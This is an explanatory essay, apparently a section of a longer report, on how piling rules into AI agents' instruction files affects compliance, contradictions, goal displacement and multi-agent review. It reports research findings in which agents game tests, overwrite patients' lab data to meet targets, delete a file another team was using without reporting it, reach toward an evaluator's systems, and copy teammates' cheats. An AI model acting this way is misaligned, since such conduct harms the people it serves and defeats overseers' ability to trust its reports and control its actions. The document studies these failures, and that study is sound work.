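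One study of restaurants measured a rule's complexity by its number of components and its number of connections to other rules. Restaurants were more likely to break rules that scored higher on either measure, but only rules with more connections were also more likely to be broken again. One plausible reason is that a cook can learn a long procedure after an inspector points out a missed step, whereas correcting a violation of one rule may disrupt compliance with the rules connected to it.

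Judging by the figures, each inspection involved about 80 rule checks, so complying with all of them would be hard for people too. A kitchen that obeyed each rule 99% of the time, with independent lapses, would have no violations in only 45% of inspections. But the researchers compared rules with each other, not long rule books with short ones. Their results are closest to the finding that agents do worse on some constraints than others, and provide little evidence about what happens when an organization adds more rules.

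Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2023) argue in *How policy growth affects policy implementation* that government agencies whose duties grow faster than their staff and budgets must practise policy triage, deciding which policies to carry out properly and which to delay or neglect. For instance, an environmental office might keep up with permits for new factories but inspect existing ones less often.

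*Administrative overload and policy triage* (Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach, 2025) offers causal evidence from the US Acid Rain Program, which gave public authorities new work on air pollution. The paper finds that adding a policy without adding capacity leads to triage, so a new policy can make the policies already in place less effective overall.

Overload affects some agencies more than others. Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025), in the *Conclusion* of a later book, report that some countries and agencies have limited triage while others neglect tasks often and severely. In Germany, the Federal Employment Agency does less triage than the Jobcentres and the federal pension insurer. Flexible management and motivated staff help agencies absorb extra work.

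### Different causes and different remedies

People and agents can both comply less as their rules increase, but for different reasons. An overloaded official may understand every policy but lack the time to apply them all, so more staff or fewer cases would help even under the same rules. An agent that starts a fresh session for each refund carries over no fatigue, so giving it fewer refunds would not improve how it handles each one.

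In models, the interference arises within one context, where the model has to apply all the relevant rules while producing one answer or series of actions. Researchers have measured this interference better than they have explained it. Vasileva found little evidence that particular pairs of constraints disrupt each other, except when both depend on the same feature of the text. She notes that the point where models start to fail is similar to estimates of human working memory capacity, which is only a few items, but she does not claim that the mechanism is the same.

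Agencies can also protect their most important duties when they cannot perform them all. In Vasileva's tests, the decline in models' compliance depended on the type of constraint. Compliance with constraints on a text's overall structure, such as its number of words or sentences, fell twice as fast as compliance with constraints on particular words or letters. With at least eight constraints, models still avoided a forbidden word about 90% of the time. The agent at the refund desk might therefore follow a ban on saying "unfortunately" more reliably than a version of R3 that requires a running total of the refunds on each order, even though the second rule protects far more money.

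## Rules that contradict each other

No agent, however capable, can obey two rules that require incompatible actions. The risk of such a conflict rises quickly as a file gets longer, because each new rule could clash with every rule already in it. A set of n rules contains this many pairs:

pairs = n(n − 1)/2

The refund desk's five rules form 10 pairs. Chakrabarti's median file has 39 rules and 741 pairs, and a file of 131 rules has 8,515 pairs. An operator who adds a fortieth rule to the median file creates 39 new pairs and probably checks few of them for contradictions.

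Most pairs of rules don't conflict. R4 and R5 never apply together, because a lost parcel has no delivery date from which to count 30 days. R1 and R2 apply together to almost every refund, but one is about finding the order and the other is about where the money goes, so the agent can follow both.

R2 and R5 are usually compatible too. When the carrier confirms that a parcel is lost, the refund agent refunds the customer the same day, to the card used for the order. The rules conflict if the customer has since closed that card. The agent can send the refund to a new card and break R2, or wait for the customer to resolve the problem with the bank and break R5.

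Suppose one refund in 50 is for a lost parcel and, independently, one in 100 involves a closed card. Both happen in one refund in 5,000, or about once every ten months if the desk pays 500 refunds a month. By then the desk has applied R5 about a hundred times without trouble, so the manager has little reason to suspect it. But if a longer file contained 20 pairs of rules that each clashed this rarely, the desk would meet a clash about twice a month.

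Checking every pair of rules would still miss some conflicts. For example, three rules might limit a reply to 50 words, require it to explain a decision, and require it to list the customer's options. Any two of these rules are compatible, but a reply may not have room to satisfy all three. The median file's 39 rules form 9,139 groups of three.

### Contradictions in coding agents' prompts

Companies have released coding agents with contradictory instructions. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) analysed the system prompts of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Mason divided Claude Code's 1,490-line prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each by topic and type (command, prohibition, advice or information). Filtering by these labels reduced the 1,540 possible pairs of blocks to between 100 and 200 worth comparing.

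This comparison produced 21 hand-labelled problems, four of them direct contradictions. One section required the agent to use its to-do list tool at all times, while the instructions for saving and proposing code changes banned the tool. In another 13 cases, the prompt repeated a rule in two or three places with slightly different wording. The copies didn't contradict one another yet, but they would if somebody changed one and not the others. Mason judged that a simple program could have found 20 of the 21 problems by looking for overlapping topics and opposite commands.

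Mason also had language models read each prompt and note anything interesting. Each model received the previous models' notes and looked for something new. Ten models produced 116 findings on Claude Code's prompt, two produced 15 on Codex CLI's, and three produced 21 on Gemini CLI's.

The total of 152 is a poor guide to the number of contradictions. The models rated 41 of the findings as "curious" and only 14 as "alarming". Mason acknowledges in the October 2026 revision that nobody recorded which findings were correct. Some findings are easy to confirm, though. Gemini CLI had to explain every tool call in a sentence before making it, but also had to keep its output under three lines and avoid narrating its tool use. It could not do all of this on a task that needed several tool calls.

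Mason suggests that the kind of conflict depends on how a prompt is organized:

| Agent | Lines in prompt | Structure | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,490 | One long document | General rules contradict the rules for particular tasks |
| Codex CLI | 298 | Short and simple | Few contradictions, but also fewer abilities |
| Gemini CLI | 245 | Separate modules that software joins together | Modules work alone but clash in combination |

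This is a hypothesis, because there was only one prompt of each type. Claude Code's prompt was also about five times as long as the others, and Mason searched it more thoroughly. Still, rule accretion would produce contradictions like those in Claude Code's prompt if one person wrote a general rule and another later added an exception without revising the general rule. Mason infers this history from the prompt's text rather than from a record of edits.

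The analysis covers only the prompts, so it doesn't show that the contradictions caused mistakes. A sensible reader would probably treat the ban on the to-do list as an exception to the general rule, and a model may do the same.

### Compatible rules that clash in practice

Models also fail to combine some rules that a careful writer could follow together. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave three models 22 instructions about the form of an answer, both singly and in all 231 possible pairs. Fifteen of the pairs are logically impossible, such as writing at most 50 words and at least 150. For each pair, they calculated how far the two instructions interfere:

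interaction = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)

The interaction between two instructions is P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B). P(A) and P(B) are the shares of answers that obey each instruction when the model receives it alone, and P(A and B) is the share that obey both when the model receives both. A score of zero means that neither instruction affects the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always wrote exactly five bullet points when that was its only instruction, and always included a section of assumptions when that was its only instruction. When it received both instructions, it never followed both. The interaction was therefore 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, the worst possible score, even though the model could have listed its assumptions among the five bullet points.

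Sonnet had such clashes in 26 of the 216 logically possible pairs, or 12%. It also did better than expected on 42 pairs. For example, an instruction to name sources worked better alongside one that required a section for them. Neither figure would carry over to the refund desk, because these instructions all shape the same short text, while the desk's rules mostly concern different steps.

Clashes between pairs of instructions also don't explain why some models follow so little of a long list. GPT-5-mini had fewer clashing pairs than the other two models, but given 20 instructions at once, it followed only 20% of them, compared with 60% for Sonnet, so its main difficulty was probably the number of instructions.

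### Noticing a conflict without reporting it

Models often recognise a contradiction when asked about it but don't mention it when they meet it during a task. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 100 tasks, such as writing an email or a travel plan, and added constraints that contradicted the original ones. They then asked models whether the instructions conflicted. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms.

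The models then had to carry out the tasks. With one or two conflicts in the instructions, GPT-4o went ahead without comment 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned the problem in 45% of cases, usually to ask the user what to do. The Claude models mentioned the problem more often when there were more conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 32% with one or two conflicts to 64% with five or six. An agent may therefore be least likely to mention a contradiction when it is the only one in a long instruction file.

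Mason argues that an agent cannot detect a contradiction in the instructions it is carrying out. Results from He and colleagues suggest a less strict limit, since the same models could find conflicts when asked to look for them. An operator could therefore have a model check the instruction file before any agent uses it.

Telling the working agent to ask about conflicts works less well. When told to do this, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of the tasks with a conflict, but also on 40% of those without one. If one refund case in 100 contained a conflict, the manager would get about one useful question and 40 needless ones for every 100 cases, and would soon stop reading them.

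### Which instruction wins

An agent that does not ask which of two contradictory instructions to follow has to choose, and its choice can depend on where the instructions appear. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models contradictory instructions on matters such as where to save a file, and moved them to different places.

When both lines were in one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line followed the first, depending on the model. When each line had its own message, only 23% to 63% did. He and colleagues found the opposite tendency within a single message, where models were more likely to favor a constraint if it came later. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so neither gives operators a general rule about order.

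Putting an important rule in the system prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it either, although developers train some models to rank system messages above users' messages. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with a later line, every model from the Qwen family followed the later line in most cases. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which were trained to follow such a ranking, followed the policy in 63% and 76% of the conflicts in which they followed one side. At the refund desk, a model could therefore break R2 when a customer politely asks for payment to a new card.

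These choices are also hard to predict. When three or five lines conflicted, Laddha and colleagues correctly predicted which one a model would follow in only 44% to 70% of replies, even using that model's own record with the same sources in the same order. The models rarely mentioned what they had dropped. A keyword search found that at most 2.92% of replies to two-way conflicts flagged the conflict or hedged.

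Operators can state which rule takes priority when two conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow such priorities, using 853 tasks whose instructions carried up to 12 numbered priority levels. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the tasks correctly. That figure overstates how hard it is to resolve conflicts, because a model failed a task if it broke any one of the instructions that took priority.

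A separate comparison on programming tasks isolates the effect better. The researchers kept the number of winning instructions the same and added others that the model should ignore. Accuracy was 7 to 24 percentage points lower with 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts than with six levels and no conflicts. Overruled instructions can therefore lower accuracy even when the prompt makes clear which rule wins.

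More reasoning helped at least some models. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the programming tasks rose from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% at the high setting. Rankings with fewer levels also seem easier to follow. Laddha and colleagues tested rankings with at most six levels, and the largest Qwen model, when it could reason first, followed the stated priority in 95% of the replies that chose a side. A refund desk that only needs to rank R2 above R5 is much closer to these tests than to a ranking with 12 levels.

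### Repairing the rule set

An operator may prefer to rewrite a contradictory file rather than let the agent choose which rule to follow. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 do this in a single step. It grouped the instructions by type, merged those that overlapped and added a note on which to prefer where two conflicted. The operator needs to do the rewrite only once and can reuse the result for every later task.

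The rewrite helped the weakest model most. Across lists of eight to 20 instructions, the share that GPT-5-mini followed rose by 11.0 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's share rose by 3.3. Sonnet's own share fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Just reordering the list or making it longer did little for the two weaker models, so the new wording seems to have mattered. Even after the rewrite, GPT-5-mini broke about two thirds of its instructions when given 20.

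When two rules cannot both be followed, rewording them does not remove the conflict. Someone has to understand what both rules are for, then drop or narrow one of them. That work can become very expensive, as Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, found in the 1980s. DEC used XCON, an expert system (a program built from hand-written if-then rules), to work out the configuration of each computer it sold.

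XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980, according to Polit. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that it had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. The number of rules had grown about eightfold, but the number of pairs of rules had grown 68-fold, from 281,000 to 19.2 million. DEC's staff had to change about 12 rules every working day, and each change could affect how other rules behaved. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it had become so hard to change that DEC developed a new programming language, RIME, for its successor.

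XCON's if-then rules had one advantage over an instruction file: OPS5, the language they were written in, used a fixed procedure to choose among rules that applied at the same moment. The procedure favoured rules that involved the newest data, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Conflict Resolution*. A language model has no such published procedure for choosing between two instructions written in English.

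Fixed tie-breaking did not make XCON easy to maintain, however. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call its maintenance a "nightmare". They argue that large rule-based systems are hard to modify because developers usually don't specify what each rule is supposed to do. They also expect rules to behave more predictably if programmers state explicitly how to choose between them. Operators who inherit an agent's instruction file without the reasons behind it face a similar problem.

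PTC's *Rule Validation to Prevent Conflicts with Other Rules*, a manual for product configuration software, describes a check that blocks a new rule if it conflicts with an existing one. The check is possible because the rules take a few fixed forms, such as one option including or excluding another. The check could not find the conflict between R2 and R5 because neither rule mentions a closed card.

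### Asking, waiting and ignoring

People often cope with contradictory rules by ignoring some of them. According to *Working to Rule*, a page by the IWW labour union, many workplace rules are unworkable, and managers often tacitly accept that staff ignore them. Workers in a dispute can therefore cause confusion by following every rule to the letter. The union has an interest in describing rules this way, but the tactic could hardly work if staff already followed every rule.

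Researchers disagree about whether such departures from the rules are a failure or a skill. Hale and Borys contrast two views of safety rules in *Working to rule, or working safely?*. On one view, rules set fixed limits and managers should suppress violations. On the other, competence is largely the ability to adapt rules to different real situations.

*Formal and Informal Safety Management*, by Mascini, Bacharias and Abaaziz, offers some support for the second view from a survey of 265 people at a Dutch energy company. The effect of formal safety management on reported accidents and incidents depended on workers' informal ways of coping, which helped the formal system work. The data were self-reported, and they do not show that ignoring any particular rule was safe. They suggest that a contradictory rule book can do less damage than its text implies, as long as experienced people apply it.

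A human clerk who finds that a customer's card is closed could ask the manager, leave the case until morning, or quietly pay the new card if the shop has known the customer for years. An agent can ask only if the scaffold lets it contact a person and stop without deciding the case. To wait, it also needs somewhere to record the open case and software that starts a new session when the answer arrives. If the scaffold offers only payment or refusal, the agent has no good way to handle the conflict.

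Agents can ignore a rule without any special arrangement, and in these experiments they usually did so without saying so. The clerk may know that R2 is meant to stop thieves and can judge whether this customer is likely to be one. The agent has only the wording of R2, which doesn't mention thieves, and its choice may depend on which of the two rules is listed first.

The manager could settle this clash by adding an exception to R5. If the original card is closed, the agent should hold the payment and tell both the customer and the manager the same day. The customer waits longer, but R2 still protects the shop from thieves. The exception makes R5 longer and adds a condition that could clash with the next rule the manager writes.

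## Following the rule while missing its purpose

An agent can obey every rule in its file and still fail the person it works for, because a rule is only a means to an end. The refund desk's R4 exists to stop people returning worn coats. It doesn't help the shop when the agent uses it to turn away a customer whose kettle the maker has just recalled as dangerous. Research on bureaucracies predicts this kind of failure, which is known as goal displacement.

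### How a rule becomes an end in itself

In an account first published in 1940, Merton argues that a bureaucracy works only if people can predict what its officials will do, so it presses them to be methodical and disciplined. Written regulations aren't enough unless officials also feel strongly about doing things properly, and the organization encourages that feeling with careers that reward conformity.

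A bureaucracy tends to encourage too much devotion to its rules. Merton compares the excess to the margin of safety that an engineer builds into a bridge. On most days it does no harm, but officials gradually become devoted to the details of procedure instead of the organization's aims, and they come to follow rules for their own sake rather than because the rules work.

Problems start when a case arises that the rule's writers did not foresee. An official who still saw the rule as a means would notice that it no longer worked and look for another way, but one who sees it as an end applies it anyway. Merton's extreme example is the "bureaucratic virtuoso", who never forgets a rule and is therefore unable to help many clients. General rules also sort people into categories, which makes it easy to overlook what is unusual about a client. Officials seldom fully realise that anything is wrong,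 because they have come to value the rules for their own sake.

Merton argues that the same discipline that makes an office efficient in general makes it inefficient in special cases. He supports this with illustrations such as Balchen's citizenship papers, but such examples cannot show whether an office with 500 rules suffers more from goal displacement than one with 50.

### Ritual, gaming and cheating

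Writers use "goal displacement" for at least three kinds of behaviour, which R5, the rule on same-day refunds for lost parcels, can illustrate.

Ritual compliance means obeying a rule when doing so does no good. Suppose the carrier confirms that a parcel is lost, but the customer then writes that a neighbour had it all along. An agent that still pays the refund follows R5 but gives away the shop's money, because the parcel was never lost.

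Gaming a measure means improving it in a way that worsens what it is supposed to measure. If the manager tracks the share of these refunds that the desk pays on the day of confirmation, the agent can improve its score by waiting to ask the carrier about a missing parcel until it is ready to pay. The agent then scores 100% without breaking any rule, but customers wait longer than before.

Cheating means breaking a rule or falsifying a record to get the desired result. An agent that changes the date on a late payment has cheated.

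Merton's theory is mainly about ritual compliance, which comes from too much respect for rules, whereas cheating suggests too little. A high rate of cheating among agents therefore would not confirm his theory, even though cheating is a serious problem and also replaces a purpose with a target. Ritual compliance is much harder to measure than gaming or cheating because it looks exactly like good work in most records. Gaming and cheating can leave traces, such as a suspicious number of results just inside a limit.

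### English hospitals under targets

Public agencies are often judged by substitute measures because their results are hard to assess. Bohte and Meier (2000), in *Goal displacement*, point out that counting an agency's inspections is easier than establishing how much it has protected the environment. An agency's superiors therefore tend to judge it by how many inspections it carries out.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines the star ratings that the government introduced in 2001 for England's National Health Service organizations, known as trusts. The system eventually covered about 600 trusts. Each received a single published score based on about 50 kinds of targets, and managers whose trusts did badly risked public shame and dismissal.

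| Target | Reported improvement | What investigators also found |
|---|---|---|
| Patients spend no more than four hours in an emergency department | The share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some trusts managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but the worst managed nearly 70% in 2002–03 | A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes |
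| Nobody waits more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission | Almost nobody in England was waiting longer by March 2003 | Spot checks found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three of 41 trusts |

Keeping patients in ambulances is gaming, because the clock started only when they entered the building, whereas changing the recorded response times is cheating. In another case of gaming, a hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years. Agents can shift a problem in a similar way, as Claudius did when it gave fewer discounts but more refunds.

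Bevan and Hood conclude that a significant minority of organizations gamed the system, between 7% and 33% in the studies they cite. Those studies covered different targets and used different methods, so the range is not an estimate for the whole health service. Nobody had systematically audited the figures, many of which came from the trusts the government was judging.

The same gap makes it hard to say how much the targets achieved. In March 2003, 10% of patients on waiting lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland had waited more than a year for admission. None of these countries used star ratings, so they are a useful comparison with England. LSE, Bevan's university, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the English approach worked. Surveys of patients suggest a smaller improvement than the official figures. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96%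 of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had, up from 69% two years earlier. If the two surveys are comparable, emergency care did get faster.

This kind of pressure can also lead people to cheat together. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards* studies educators in elementary schools in the US state of Georgia who cheated on the standardized tests used to hold schools to account. Looking at individual teachers didn't adequately explain the cheating, especially in large outbreaks. Scandals tended to arise when people higher up in the school system took over the decision to break the rules.

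### Tests that contradict the task

Automated tests are the usual measure of a coding agent's success. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) checks whether an agent puts passing the tests ahead of doing the work. It takes tasks from two established benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the written description of the task. For example, the description might require a program to answer 2 where the altered test expects 3. Agents have instructions to follow the description, so they can pass only by taking an illegitimate shortcut, and an honest agent would score 0%.

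GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in a set drawn from real software projects with many files, but 2.9% of short, self-contained puzzles altered in the same way. When the tests for the larger projects openly contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50% and OpenAI's o3 in 49%.

How often the agents cheated on the puzzles depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Under looser prompts, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time and o3 more than 85%. The strictest prompt, which told the agent to stop and explain if a test was wrong, cut those rates to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the larger projects, a strict prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a human worked better there. It cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

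Some of the behaviour under the loosest prompt may be due to conflicting rules more than cheating. That prompt told the agent both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, and didn't specify which mattered more. The strict prompt did, so the remaining cases are harder to excuse. Even so, cheating should be less common in ordinary work, where there is usually an honest way to pass, than in the benchmark, where there is none.

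Hiding the tests from the agents brought successful cheating close to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Bevan and Hood suggest a similar remedy for public services. They compare it to speed cameras, where drivers may know a camera's location but not whether it is switched on. A trust that doesn't know exactly what inspectors will measure cannot arrange its work around the measure, but it also has less guidance on what to improve.

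### Rules that lose to a number

Agents must follow more rules in office work than in a coding test. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent has ethical, legal or safety rules in its system prompt and a performance target in its task. In one, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must accept only those who meet the medical criteria. It needs 50 patients a day, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model treated the other 25 patients' laboratory results as data entry errors and overwrote them.

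The 2026 revision of the benchmark covers 12 models. Four language models judged each run, and a run counted as a violation if their median score indicated deliberate misconduct. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, while GPT-5.5 had violations in 21.2% of its runs and Grok 4.20 in 62.8%. Most models had violation rates of 25% or higher.

Each scenario came in two versions. One included a demand for the result ("we must ensure…"), while the other only made clear that a good figure would be welcome. Across the 473 pairs of completed runs, agents broke their constraints in 34% of runs with the demand and 29% without it, so the violations mostly did not depend on a direct order.

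The setting mattered far more. Models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when the task was to check experimental data for a journal submission, but in 4.5% when almost the same task was part of an application to renew a government grant. Li and colleagues suggest that models may associate the two settings with different risks and responsibilities, but the study tested only one scenario of each kind, so some other difference between them could be responsible.

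The scenarios are artificial stress tests, and no human checked the judges' scores. The benchmark also cannot detect ritual compliance. An agent that refused to recruit any patients because some were ineligible would presumably get a perfect safety score while being useless to the clinic.

### The latest models

Leading models now cheat much less on some tests, but the gap between models is large. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with others from the news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

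| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating to include tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent meant to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Because this definition is broad, the tracker's rates combine gaming with cheating.

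The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it examined. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which agents had to break into a simulated computer system while staying within set limits. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates are minimums because the automated monitor may have missed some attempts. In the starkest case, AISI had accidentally made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems.

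These results don't show steady progress from one model generation to the next. AISI's tasks were harder to complete honestly than everyday work, so its rates can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's lower ones. Li and colleagues ran older and newer models on identical scenarios and found that violations fell in five product families and rose in four. OpenAI's violation rate rose from 6.3% with GPT-5.1 to 21.2% with GPT-5.5.

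Evidence from everyday use is limited. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. The model labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking (satisfying a check without doing the task) and 43.4% as overeagerness. Nobody has verified the complaints. Users can also report only the reward hacking they notice, so its true share could be considerably higher.

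### Careers, training and prompts

Agents have no careers to protect, so if they behave like Merton's officials, the cause must be something else, most plausibly their training or the text they read.

Developers train models partly by rewarding them for reaching a desired result. If the program that grants the reward accepts a shortcut, training makes the shortcut more likely. Gray Swan's results fit this explanation, because the models behaved very differently in the same scenarios. AISI found no clear link between cheating and a model's general ability, and concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. InternetUA also cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways, so learning to cheat on some tasks can affect behaviour well beyond them.

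This is closer to the English hospitals than to Merton's officials, who were under pressure to conform. A hospital manager who could lose a job over waiting times and a model rewarded in training for passing tests have both been under pressure to produce a result that others can measure.

The wording of the prompt also matters. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, a few sentences moved the same model from almost always cheating on the puzzles to almost never cheating. A rule or target can dominate an agent's behaviour because of how the prompt presents it, even if the agent has no lasting attachment to it. Operators therefore have a remedy that no ministry has, because they can change the emphasis between sessions.

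Agents can also recognize the problem afterwards more readily than Merton's officials. When Li and colleagues asked models to judge records of their own violations, the models rated their conduct as unethical in 83% of cases. But when AISI asked models about their own cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Judging a record is a different task from answering for oneself, and AISI's models may have sincerely misunderstood what the rules allowed. Still, Li and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with a model that has lost sight of the purpose of its rules.

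### Cheating that spreads between agents

Bevan and Hood warn that honest organizations may start gaming once they learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. Agents that share their work can change even faster. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated.

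The cheating carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated on the next task 70% of the time, even though the shared record for that task was empty, compared with 32% for agents that had never seen one. Even after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

The agents probably had a different reason from the hospital managers. A manager copies a rival's trick to avoid falling behind in the ratings, whereas an agent may treat earlier work in its context as an example to follow. The consequence for an operator is still similar, since a shared record of past work can pass on bad methods along with useful ones.

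### Adding rules against gaming

An operator who catches an agent cheating will probably add a rule against it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested this remedy on 22 models and 23 security puzzles under three sets of instructions. One set had no rule against cheating. Another told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The strictest listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

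The rules cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating under the strictest instructions, and the instructions increased cheating in four models. The remaining cheating involved fewer internet searches and more attempts to find answers in the testing system itself. An operator who counted only internet searches would have overestimated the benefit.

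The prediction that longer rule files make agents lose sight of their purpose is still untested. Kouremetis comes close to testing whether rule accretion causes this goal displacement, but the strictest prompt added warnings and consequences as well as prohibitions, so the effect of the number of rules is unknown. Eliav and McMillan varied the length of the instructions but measured compliance, while Zhong, Li and their colleagues measured gaming or violations without varying the number of rules.

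The tools for such a test largely exist. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable loopholes into programming tasks, so that software can identify cheating without a judge's opinion. A researcher could run those tasks with five, 40 and 130 ordinary rules in the instruction file and compare how often agents cheat. Testing for ritual compliance would need different tasks, in which following a rule plainly defeats its purpose, such as refunding a parcel that the customer has already received. The researcher would record whether the agent issues the refund, makes an exception or asks.

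## Adding reviewers, managers and other roles

An operator who no longer trusts written rules can hand part of the work to another agent. A reviewer catches errors that the first agent missed, a manager settles disputes about what to do next, and an approver blocks risky actions until it has checked them. The refund desk's reviewer is also the approver that R3 requires for refunds above $200.

A role adds work to every case it handles. A reviewer has to read the case and reply while the customer waits. Each handover also reduces the case to a summary, and the next agent cannot consider anything the summary leaves out.

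Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose that each month the desk proposes 50 refunds above $200 and gets one wrong. If the reviewer catches half of the wrong payments and returns a tenth of the correct ones, then every two months it stops one bad payment and delays about ten good ones. The reviewer is worthwhile if a typical error costs $1,900, but not if it costs $5 in postage.

Dividing the work can also leave nobody responsible for the whole case. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) describe a customer who receives credits from several service agents. Each credit is within that agent's own limit, but together they exceed the company's cap. In their simulation, the agents could avoid this by looking up earlier credits to the same customer. R3 leaves a similar gap at the refund desk if its limit applies to each payment separately.

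### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled a detailed record of what goes wrong in multi-agent systems, based on 1,642 traces (full logs of single runs) from seven frameworks. These frameworks are ready-made systems for running a team of agents. In one of them, ChatDev, agents play the chief executive, technology chief, programmer, reviewer and tester of a software company. The frameworks failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, but the rates can't be used to rank them because each framework was given different tasks.

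Six experts first read about 150 traces without a list of expected failures and named the problems they found. Three of them then labelled traces separately and refined the definitions until they largely agreed. This produced a list of 14 kinds of failure. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. In a check against human experts, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of its labels were correct.

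The table gives each failure's share of the total. The failures and percentages come from Cemri and colleagues, but the last column is an informal, untested judgement based on their definitions.

| Failure | Share of failures | What might plausibly help |
|---|---|---|
| Agents don't recognise that the task is finished | 12.4% | A new rule |
| An agent guesses instead of asking for clarification | 6.8% | A new rule |
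| The run ends too early | 6.2% | A new rule |
| An agent withholds information that another needs | 0.85% | A new rule |
| An agent breaks the requirements of the task | 11.8% | A new role |
| Nobody checks the result, or the check is incomplete | 8.2% | A new role |
| The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% | A new role |
| Agents repeat steps they have already finished | 15.7% | Neither |
| An agent's action doesn't match its own reasoning | 13.2% | Neither |
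| A check reaches the wrong verdict | 9.1% | Neither |
| An agent loses the recent conversation | 2.8% | Neither |
| The conversation restarts unexpectedly | 2.2% | Neither |
| An agent ignores what another agent told it | 1.9% | Neither |
| An agent steps outside its role | 1.5% | Neither |

A rule seems most useful where agents lack a clear instruction, for example on when to stop or what to pass on. These cases make up 26% of failures. A further 27% might call for an added role, because a fresh reader could compare the work with the original request. Another rule would probably do little for agents that already ignore the requirements. When Cemri and colleagues told ChatDev to write a word game without a fixed word list, it still used one.

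The remaining 46% of failures would probably need better software or a better model. A program can detect a repeated step or preserve a conversation, and an agent that ignores other agents may also ignore a newly added one. This estimate is least certain for actions that contradict an agent's reasoning. If a reviewer could reliably spot these, the share of failures that neither a rule nor a role would help would fall to a third.

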